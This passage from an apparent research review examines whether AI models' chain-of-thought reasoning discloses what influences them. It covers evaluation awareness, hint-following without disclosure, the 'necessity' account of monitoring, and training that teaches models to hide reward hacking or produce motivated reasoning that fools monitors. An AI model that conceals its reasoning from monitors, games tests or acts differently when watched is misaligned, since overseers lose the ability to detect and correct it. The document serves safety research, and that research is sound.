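Models can mention being evaluated less often even as they become more aware of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI figures on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. The question may have prompted some of the recognition, so these figures don't prove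 that Opus 4.6 had noticed the test while working.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates the model's activations into text instead of asking the model. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that contain what the activation encodes.

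The researchers applied this method to Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine tests of ability. They sampled 50 points in each response and counted it as showing awareness of being tested if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a figure of 16% on a test for destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary programming benchmark. The figure was below 1% in real conversations with users.

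This is one of the few results with something like a harmless comparison. Opus 4.6 mentioned its awareness in more than 5% of responses on only one test, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. If it concealed its awareness specifically when its safety was in question, it should have been more open about it on SWE-bench.

The percentages are rough, because the descriptions sometimes contain false details and the one-in-50 rule is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests rather than to estimate how often the model is aware.

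Other tools are not yet reliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's activations whether the sign would appear, using ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool, but not Anthropic's method. None of these tools was consistently better than chance.

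Awareness of being evaluated matters as an undesirable influence only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models acting as agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate on safety tests. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised the rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. A model's guess about what the test is for may therefore be a more important omission from its reasoning than its awareness of being tested.

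Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 does seem to behave differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post describing a few days' work, reports that the model's cheating rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7% when a line added to the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The effect may differ when a model recognises a test without being told.

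Anthropic has tried to measure directly how recognising a test affects Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an investigator with access to the model's internal states linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

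### The missing harmless comparison

The outcome gap is the difference between how often models disclose bad influences and how often they disclose harmless ones. Most of these studies measure only one of those rates, so they can't show that models are less open about bad influences. Karvonen and Marks found a disclosure rate of zero for race and gender, but if Claude would also never have mentioned being influenced by a résumé's layout, the gap would be zero.

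The choice of topics adds to the problem. Researchers study race because discrimination matters, and few would audit a model for a preference about page layout. The automated search is less selective about topics, but it reports only factors that models rarely mention. To tell whether improper influences are overrepresented among the unmentioned ones, we also need to know how many influences of each kind the models did mention.

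The answer also depends on which harmless influences are used for comparison. Models often mention influences that are relevant to the decision. In the hiring task, for example, they discussed international experience and how close a candidate lived to the job. For QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the search discarded about 97% of candidate factors because the model already cited them, and many of these were probably ordinary criteria such as income. Race and gender look unusually hidden when compared with factors like these.

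But income, unlike race, is a proper basis for a loan decision and is useful in an argument for or against the loan. A fair comparison would change only whether the factor is acceptable, by using a harmless one that is as irrelevant to the applicant's merits as race is. The closest examples so far are the pattern of A's, the lean towards yes or no and perhaps the formal tone, and models tend not to mention those either.

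Arcuschin and colleagues could adapt their search to make this comparison. They would test every proposed factor for influence, including those the model often cites, and report how often the model discloses each one. Independent raters who hadn't seen those rates could then judge whether each factor was proper and relevant. Comparing proper and improper factors that are all irrelevant and have similar influence would show whether impropriety itself affects disclosure.

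### Two explanations for the silence

One explanation for these omissions is that training discourages models from disclosing certain influences. Human raters may give a lower score to an answer in which the model states that it relied on a stereotype, and a model that learns to leave such statements out of its answers may also leave them out of its reasoning.

The other is that mentioning the influence doesn't help with the task. Models write things down to work out an intermediate result, recall a fact or check a doubtful step. Stating that the applicant's name sounds Black serves none of these purposes, so the model has no reason to write it, even if the name affects what it writes next.

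In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) called this second process "nudged reasoning" and tested for it in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took 40 exam questions on which a professor's wrong opinion had influenced the model, and for each chose a trace that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the trace off after each sentence, pasted each resulting opening into a prompt without the opinion, and had the model continue it 100 times.

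The model reached the wrong answer more often when it was given more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The opinion had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

The same paper applied the idea to hiring. Qwen3-8B assessed eight résumés for an IT job under names suggesting different races and genders. Differences in what the model wrote about the candidates, such as whether it called them overqualified, statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. That figure may be too high, because some sentences may only have announced a decision the model had already made. If it is roughly right, most of the bias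 passes through the written reasoning, but a monitor would need to compare many traces to detect it, because a single trace would show only a plausible remark about seniority.

The two explanations make the same prediction about race in hiring but differ about other influences.

| Influence | If training discourages admissions | If models omit what doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Improper and no use in the argument (race) | Omitted | Omitted |
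| Harmless and no use in the argument (formal tone) | Mentioned more often than race | Omitted about as often as race |
| Improper but useful to write down (a plan to get around an access check) | Omitted where possible | Mentioned |

The harmless influences found so far favour the second explanation, as does a result from the reversed questions. A version of Llama with no training on human feedback had a 3.25% rate of unfaithful pairs, compared with 2.09% for a later version with such training. If feedback were the main cause, the version without it should have had the lower rate. The evidence is limited because the rates also reflect how strongly each version leaned towards yes or no.

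But usefulness alone doesn't easily explain why models differ so much on the same task. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Noting an applicant's race should be about equally useful to both models, so differences in training probably contribute. They may also have contributed to the decline in openness between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Experiments that alter training give more direct evidence that training can suppress disclosure.

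If usefulness is the main cause, these omissions are weak evidence of how models would handle more complicated misconduct. A preference for certain names can affect a decision through small changes in emphasis, without the kind of planning that a model may have to write out.

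## Does the difficulty of the task matter more than whether the action is bad?

A model may leave a bad action out of its reasoning only because it didn't need to work the action out in writing. According to this explanation, the necessity account, a trace contains whatever the model had to compute in writing, good or bad, and may omit anything the model could compute internally. If necessity fully explained the omissions, harmless and bad actions that needed the same amount of written reasoning would be equally visible, and the outcome gap between them would be zero.

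The evidence supports much of this. But models often write out things they could have computed internally, and even when they need to write out their reasoning, they sometimes leave out something that influenced them.

### Computation and rationalisation

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a 2025 paper led by Scott Emmons, distinguishes two roles that a chain of thought can play. When it is a rationalisation, the model has already computed the answer internally and the text justifies it afterwards. When it is a computation, the problem is too hard to solve without writing down intermediate results, so the text helps to produce the answer. A model can therefore leave its real reason out of a rationalisation without changing the answer, but it can't reach the result of a computation if it leaves out a necessary step.

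Emmons's group tested this with two kinds of hint on graduate-level science questions. A simple hint states the answer. A complex hint encodes it, for example as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, and the answer is C. Google's Gemini models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but when they followed a complex hint, they worked it out in their written reasoning.

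Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. For each model, they used 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so a model that followed a wrong hint could usually have found the right answer itself. They counted how often the model gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer when there was no hint.

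For simple hints, the rate of this concealed following exceeded the baseline by 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 points for GPT-5.5, with the other models in between. For complex hints, it exceeded the baseline by at most 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

Part of that difference arises because models seldom followed complex hints. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models were unable to use the hints silently or just less inclined to use them. The judge also counted a simple hint as disclosed only if the trace attributed the answer to it, but counted a complex hint as disclosed if the trace just carried out the decoding. A model that wrote "23 + 3 = 26, remainder 2, so C" without saying where the sum came from would count as disclosing the hint. This standard is reasonable, because an unexplained sum in the middle of a chemistry question would probably alert a monitor,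 but it makes complex hints more likely to count as disclosed.

### Models that write when they don't need to

Dhoot and Hao also measured how much each model needed its CoT to decode a hint:

decode-necessity = accuracy at decoding with a CoT − accuracy when forced to answer immediately

A model that always decodes a four-option hint correctly in writing, but can only guess without writing, would have a decode-necessity of 100% − 25%, or 75 percentage points. This measures ability and does not depend on how often the model chooses to follow the hint.

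The experiment used five kinds of encoded hint at three levels of difficulty. Nearly every model could decode every kind with a chain of thought, but what they could decode without one varied. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode the multiplication hints without a chain of thought, while most of the others could not. Almost all the models could solve short elimination puzzles without one, but OLMo3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B needed it.

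Making the multiplications longer had little effect. This is not very surprising, because the hints required only the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. A hint with longer numbers may therefore look much harder to a person but need no more written working.

Models mostly disclosed the hints they followed, even when they could decode them silently, which suggests that needing to write out the decoding was not their only reason for openness. Among runs that followed a hint, the concealment rate stayed below 30% for every combination of model, hint and difficulty, including those where writing made no difference to accuracy. Concealment had little or no correlation with how much a model needed to write to decode the hint.

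Dhoot and Hao suspect that training has made writing out their work a firm habit for models, and warn that this openness could disappear if developers optimised models against monitors. But GPT-5.5 still concealed its use of plainly stated answers in at least 38% of all runs in the first experiment. The puzzles may have produced more openness because even an easy puzzle gives a model something to work out, whereas a stated answer doesn't.

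METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a related case with far more data. It examines whether a reader can learn enough from a CoT that doesn't fully describe the model's reasoning. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were integers that would be hard to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

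The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. METR classed a clue as requiring a CoT if the model, when answering immediately, gave the clue's solution a probability of no more than 1%. It then applied two standards of faithfulness. The strict one required the trace to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step in working the clue out.

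In an invented example from METR, a model is given the clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. It writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and later that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The trace fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the clue, but passes the relaxed one because it includes the calculation.

Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful traces among 21,272 in which the clue required a CoT. The models were not reliably faithful under the strict standard, even on complex clues, because they wrote out the calculation they needed without always saying where it came from.

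A separate detector, OpenAI's o3, did well without such admissions. It read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. It still caught 99% of clue use when the model could understand the clue without written reasoning, which is where the necessity account gives the least reason to expect monitoring to work.

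The experiment's design made detection somewhat easier. The runs with clues used problems that the model couldn't solve, while the honest runs used problems it had solved before. If a trace shows the model failing at a problem and then arriving at the right answer, that is suspicious regardless of what else the trace discloses. An agent that weakens a test may not leave a similar gap in its reasoning. The models also tended to ignore the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

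### When the written steps affect the answer

In the error-planting test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu took correct solutions by Google's Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, cut the text off there, and had the model continue.

| Benchmark | Model's normal accuracy | Continuations that carried the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
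| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In school mathematics, the model nearly always recovered the right answer, usually without mentioning the error in the altered step. Its answer didn't depend on that step. On harder tasks, the answer depended on the written reasoning more often. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to the task's difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error.

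That split probably understates how much the type of error matters. On arithmetic problems within BIG-Bench Hard, an altered number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, but a misleading sentence did so less than 25% of the time. A task can also be difficult without requiring written computation. Among the MMLU subjects, planted errors carried through most often in "global facts" (53.7%), which mainly tests recall. A model that hasn't learned a fact may rely on a false statement about it, even when the question requires no long calculation.

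*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's written reasoning with its internal state. At each point in a trace, a probe predicted the final answer from the model's activations, while a second language model identified from the text so far which answer, if any, the first had reached. On MMLU questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probe and the second model improved together.

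Boppana and colleagues measure "performative" reasoning as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improve, so a score of zero means that both improve at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. When they compared R1 with smaller models distilled from it, they could generally detect the answer earlier in larger models, so a question that requires genuine written reasoning from a small model may not require it from a large one.

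A monitor may still learn something from performative reasoning. Expressions of doubt, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the model's leaning.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report less favourable evidence for the necessity account in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, they checked at each step whether the model had internally settled on the right answer and whether the text had stated it. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model had already settled but kept writing, and replacing the text it wrote after that point had almost no effect on accuracy.

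Agreement also tended to be lower where the CoT improved performance most, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the account would predict. But the measure concerns timing, so a model that finds an answer and then honestly checks it for several sentences produces a mismatch at each one, while a model that never finds the answer produces none. Li and colleagues still show that a task can require a CoT even when much of the text is unnecessary, so a reader can't assume that every sentence in a useful trace reflects something the model needed.

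### Necessary reasoning that omits an influence

The most direct challenge to the account is an experiment by Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient, then removed one fact at a time. The results implied that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact.

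These omissions can't be rationalisations of an answer the model already had, because Bürger and colleagues included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a CoT. They explain the omissions by arguing that "necessary" can mean several things, which they rank by strictness.

| What is necessary | How the patient's age could affect a diagnosis |
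|---|---|
| Nothing has to be written | The model reaches the diagnosis internally and justifies it afterwards |
| The answer needs a CoT | The model converts laboratory values in writing, then takes age into account internally |
| The influence works through the CoT | Age subtly tilts many steps that are mainly about something else |
| The influence needs its own stretch of reasoning | The model has to spend many consecutive tokens on age |

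To find where the two facts affected the answer, the researchers took traces written without the fact and inserted the fact only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the written reasoning without appearing in it, much as a professor's opinion or an applicant's name did in the experiments on nudged reasoning.

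The judge counted a fact as disclosed only if the trace used it. Models often list all the patient's details at the start, and the judge didn't count those mentions as disclosure. A monitor that checked only whether the model had seen a fact would have done better than these results suggest.

A patient's sex is legitimate medical evidence, so the model had no misconduct to hide. Again, it did not disclose a harmless influence that needed no reasoning of its own. Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring becomes reliable only when what is being monitored requires enough dedicated reasoning. They know of only two earlier experiments that demonstrably required a CoT, including one by Emmons's group, and both found near-perfect monitoring. They think the Emmons experiment very probably met this strictest condition, because its complex hints took several steps to decode.

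### A difficulty gap that looks like an outcome gap

A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on how much writing the bad part of the task requires. A coding agent may need thousands of words to understand a bug, but very few to decide to change the expected value in a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought.

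An elaborate plan, such as sabotaging a program across several files while keeping its tests passing, is different because the agent has to keep track of which changes it has made and what each would reveal. METR expects models to benefit from writing out their reasoning when they plan this kind of covert sabotage, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer CoTs are generally easier to monitor.

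If bad actions tend to be simpler than harmless ones, an effect of difficulty on disclosure will look like an effect of badness. In the invented figures below, an agent discloses 90% of actions that need long reasoning and 30% of those that need little, whether or not the action is bad.

| Action | Needs long reasoning | Needs little reasoning | Overall disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (1,000) | 720 of 800 disclosed (90%) | 60 of 200 disclosed (30%) | 78% |
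| Bad (100) | 18 of 20 disclosed (90%) | 24 of 80 disclosed (30%) | 42% |

The overall rates give an outcome gap of 36 percentage points, although whether an action is bad has no effect on disclosure at either level of difficulty. If most bad actions were elaborate plans and most harmless ones were routine, the same agent would have a gap of −36 points. A mixture in between could also hide a real tendency to conceal.

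An overseer can expect 42% of this agent's bad actions to be visible, whether the gap comes from difficulty or concealment. But the cause determines what will change that figure. If the cause is difficulty, the gap should shrink as the agent takes on more elaborate misconduct, and developers could estimate disclosure from harmless actions that need equally little reasoning. Neither can be assumed if the cause is concealment.

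No experiment discussed so far varies both the difficulty of the task and whether the action is bad. Experiments by METR and by Dhoot and Hao varied how hard a hint was to decode, but did not compare proper and improper sources at each level of difficulty. Young and others varied the source, but used hints that were easy to read. Difficulty has had the more consistent effect across these studies. Models rarely hid their use of a hint when they had to write out the steps to decode it, while impropriety raised disclosure in some experiments and lowered it in others.

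Difficulty can't explain all of the differences in disclosure, because models also disclose wrong hints more often than right ones that are just as easy to read. A direct test could extend the matched experiment with a permitted and a prohibited document, each with the answer in plain text in one version and encoded in another. Researchers would measure how much each model needs written reasoning to decode the answer, then compare the four disclosure rates.

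### How the boundary moves

The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down has grown quickly. 凤凰网 reports that on AISI's mathematics measure, the limit rose from problems that take a strong student about 6 minutes to problems that take about 40 minutes with GPT-6 Astra. So a problem that takes the student 20 minutes used to require written reasoning but no longer does.

Another estimate, which covers more kinds of task, supports the same conclusion less precisely. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it without a CoT. It put GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) applies most of the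 same tests to Astra and concludes that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken two to four years.

The estimate for Astra depends heavily on the assumption that it would fail ten hypothetical benchmarks of longer tasks. The researchers added these because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show the limit of its ability. Adding them lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. A commenter on the post objected that Astra might well pass some of those tasks, and that the data support only a lower limit of around eight minutes.

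Results on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret, but they vary widely. Without a CoT, Astra solves only 15% of KenKen number puzzles but answers 89% of GPQA-Diamond questions, up from 64% for GPT-5.5. Boppana and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond as their example of questions that need genuine written reasoning. The score on a set of open-ended problems about strategic scheming also rose, from 36% to 85%, so the improvement extends beyond harmless subjects such as mathematics.

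Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics also rose from 77% to about 89% when the prompt included meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 500. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation without revealing any of it to a reader. A model could therefore need more tokens for a task without needing to put its reasoning into words.

Monitors still have an advantage on long tasks. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In the sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, even though it could not read the reasoning. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will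 reverse by itself. OpenAI has found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a CoT.

Evidence that a model has to write out a certain kind of bad action therefore stops applying when a more capable model replaces it. Dhoot and Hao conclude that a safety case based on CoT monitoring has to be specific to the model. Developers of an agent like Astra would need to retest which harmful plans it can complete without writing them down, including any that earlier models had to write out where a monitor could read them.

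## Can training make a model write less about its bad actions?

Training can make a model's bad actions less visible than its harmless ones, even when both need the same amount of written reasoning. The simplest case is training that penalises the model for writing about a bad intention but still rewards the bad act.

Suppose developers train the coding agent on bugs so hard that an honest attempt to fix them succeeds only 20% of the time. The agent earns 1 point if the program passes its tests and loses 0.9 points if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. These invented figures give the following average scores.

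| What the agent does | Reward for passing | Penalty for the text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weakens the test and writes about the plan | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weakens the test without mentioning the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honesty, but silent cheating still scores best by far. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because it would lower only the score for open cheating. If the agent sometimes cheats without writing about it, reinforcement learning will tend to make that more common. Honest repairs never incur the penalty, so it doesn't push the agent to write less about them. The disclosure rate therefore falls for bad actions and stays the same for harmless ones, which directly creates an outcome gap.

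Penalising the edit itself would lower the score for both kinds of cheating. But developers would need to recognise a bad edit without using the reasoning, and if they could do that reliably, they would have less need to read the reasoning.

### Penalties on the reasoning, deliberate and accidental

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first showed in 2025 that training can make a model write less about its bad actions. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks whose tests it could exploit, and lowered its reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. A small amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With more training, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating at a significant rate.

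The number of flagged runs would fall in both stages, first because the model was cheating less and then because it was hiding its cheating. Developers who watched only that number couldn't tell when the second stage had begun. OpenAI has since made it a policy not to grade the reasoning of its frontier models directly.

Google produced a similar result by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to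 36.4%.

Anyone who tracked hacking by how often the model wrote about it would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while disclosed hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking-related terms would then have come from the model writing less about each hack, or less about hacking in runs where it did not hack.

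In Google's comparison run, where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, rather than longer training alone. The disclosure rate for hacks fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. The figures don't include a rate for harmless actions, but if that rate stayed the same, the outcome gap widened by about 25 percentage points. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

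Other developers have made similar mistakes with models they later released. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training runs, mostly near the end. OpenAI discovered that it had exposed the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, to graders.

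A grader that can see a model's reasoning does not necessarily base its score on it, so exposing the reasoning may do less harm than deliberately penalizing it. OpenAI presented evidence that accidentally grading the reasoning had not made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research reviewed that evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with the analysis. Such exposure might help explain why Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but the two models probably differ in many other ways.

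### Predicting when a reward will damage the reasoning

Some experiments that put pressure on the chain of thought led models to hide things, while others left the reasoning readable. In 2026, researchers proposed an explanation that divides the reward into a part that depends only on the model's output, such as points for passing tests, and a part that depends only on the text of its reasoning. Under this explanation, the result depends on whether any text could score well on the reasoning part while accurately describing the work that the output part rewards.

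If no such text exists, the two parts conflict. For example, a penalty for writing about cheating conflicts with a reward that the model can earn by cheating, because an accurate account of the cheating would incur the penalty. The two parts are independent if such text does exist, as when a model is rewarded for reasoning in capital letters and can still disclose a hack in that style. They can also support each other, as when developers reward logically sound steps and those steps lead to better answers.

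The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, one where the model kept track of a series of coin flips and one where it put a backdoor, a hidden security weakness, into a program. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards also took much more training to satisfy, apparently because models strongly tend to write down what they are computing. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment even though the reward favoured it.

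The coin task shows that this damage isn't limited to misconduct. A penalty on length pushed the model into abbreviations that left readers unsure what it was tracking, even though counting flips is harmless. A penalty like that could lower the disclosure rate for harmless and bad actions alike and leave the outcome gap unchanged. A penalty for writing about cheating, however, conflicts with the output reward only when the model cheats, because a model making an honest repair can describe everything it does without losing any reward.

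To apply the framework, developers have to know what kind of work the output reward encourages. They know this in an experiment with a planted backdoor. In ordinary training, they would need to know which flaws in the tests the model could exploit, and they would normally fix any flaws they found.

### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

A penalty on the final answer can also obscure the reasoning, since the same model writes both. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, whose title states this result, tested it with a harmless word. The model read descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, learned which ones activated a detector, and then had to work out whether a new object would. Training penalised the word "detector" in the answer and its brief explanation but not in the reasoning, and the researchers checked whether the word also became rarer in the reasoning.

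This supports the idea that models rarely mention race or gender in hiring decisions partly because training discourages such statements in their answers. Spillover affects whatever developers penalise, so it would produce an outcome gap if they mostly penalised mentions of improper things, as safety training might.

Another indirect source of pressure is the KL penalty, a common part of reinforcement learning. It keeps a model close to its original behaviour by lowering the reward for text the original model would have been unlikely to write. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models in environments with exploitable flaws. A model trained with a KL penalty learned to exploit these flaws while its chain of thought described solving the problem honestly.

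The KL penalty is smaller for honest-sounding text, although it was not aimed at any topic. This is because a model that has never hacked is unlikely to write about hacking but often writes about solving problems. A model can reduce its penalty by writing such text while hacking only if it can carry out the hack without reasoning about it in writing. The KL penalty could produce a larger outcome gap than an ordinary length penalty would, because it favours familiar reasoning, most of which is about legitimate work.

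Models can also fail to mention a hack they learned in training when nothing in particular discourages them from mentioning it. Researchers tested this in the 2025 Anthropic study that Young's hint experiment followed, by rewarding a model for giving wrong answers that hints in the prompt pointed to. The model learned to use the hints almost every time, but in most of the training environments its reasoning mentioned them in under 2% of cases. Later papers often cite this figure as evidence that models can leave reward hacking undisclosed without being trained against a monitor.

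The result shows that a model can come to exploit a flaw far more often without becoming any more likely to disclose it. The figure alone doesn't prove that training made the model less open, because models often fail to mention plainly stated hints even without special training, and there is no matching figure for a legitimate hint that the model learned to follow equally often.

It also makes the hint experiments less reassuring. Models in those experiments often mentioned a wrong hint, probably because it contradicted their own working. After many rewards for following wrong hints, a model may no longer try to resolve the contradiction. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for changing tests could come to do so routinely, without discussing it. A monitor tested on agents encountering that opportunity for the first time would then seem more effective than it is.

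### Reasoning that persuades the monitor

Training can weaken monitoring without making the model omit anything from its reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a model to behave one way and then told it to behave another way. The model often did what its training had rewarded and argued that the instructions required it. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants.

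Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests from HarmBench. In the other four, the model chose between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and they rewarded a different option in each. After training, they gave the model a "constitution", a list of principles that favoured the opposite behaviour. The more training the model had received, the less it followed the constitution and the more it twisted the principles to justify itself. In one trace, it argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

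Howe and Carroll then asked an untrained copy of Llama whether each response followed the spirit of the constitution. In a growing number of cases, this monitor correctly spotted a violation when it saw only the final answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. This count leaves out cases in which the reasoning helped the monitor, so it doesn't show the net effect of reading it. A model that argues for breaking a rule also poses a different problem from one that doesn't mention breaking it, because the argument can lower the monitor's recall even if the trace accurately records how the model reached its decision.

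A stronger monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was fooled in at most two of 60 cases, no matter how much training the model had received. Howe and Carroll point out that developers commonly use monitors smaller than the models they watch, to save time and money. We also don't know whether a strong monitor would do as well against arguments from an equally capable model.

Motivated reasoning appeared in all five settings, including when the model had learned to choose the safe option and the constitution called for the risky one. The cause therefore appears to be a conflict between the behavior rewarded in training and the model's instructions, rather than the harmfulness of the action. But in practice, developers write most of their prohibitions against bad actions, so motivated reasoning would tend to appear where a monitor's mistakes do the most harm. Mythos 5's claims that its real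 targets were simulated may be an example.

The prompts probably encouraged some of this behaviour. In the four settings without harmful requests, Howe and Carroll asked the model to state what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the constitution, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. When they only told the model to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, but less steadily.

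### Training that makes reasoning more informative

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make a model more open. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), the reward depended only on correct answers and proper formatting, yet monitorability often rose early in training. How much it rose varied greatly with the training data.

Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on different mixtures of problems. They measured monitorability mainly with hint experiments. They calculated a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying the monitor's recall by the share of harmless cases it left unflagged. The table shows the average gain for the two models on questions about science, code and general knowledge.

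| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
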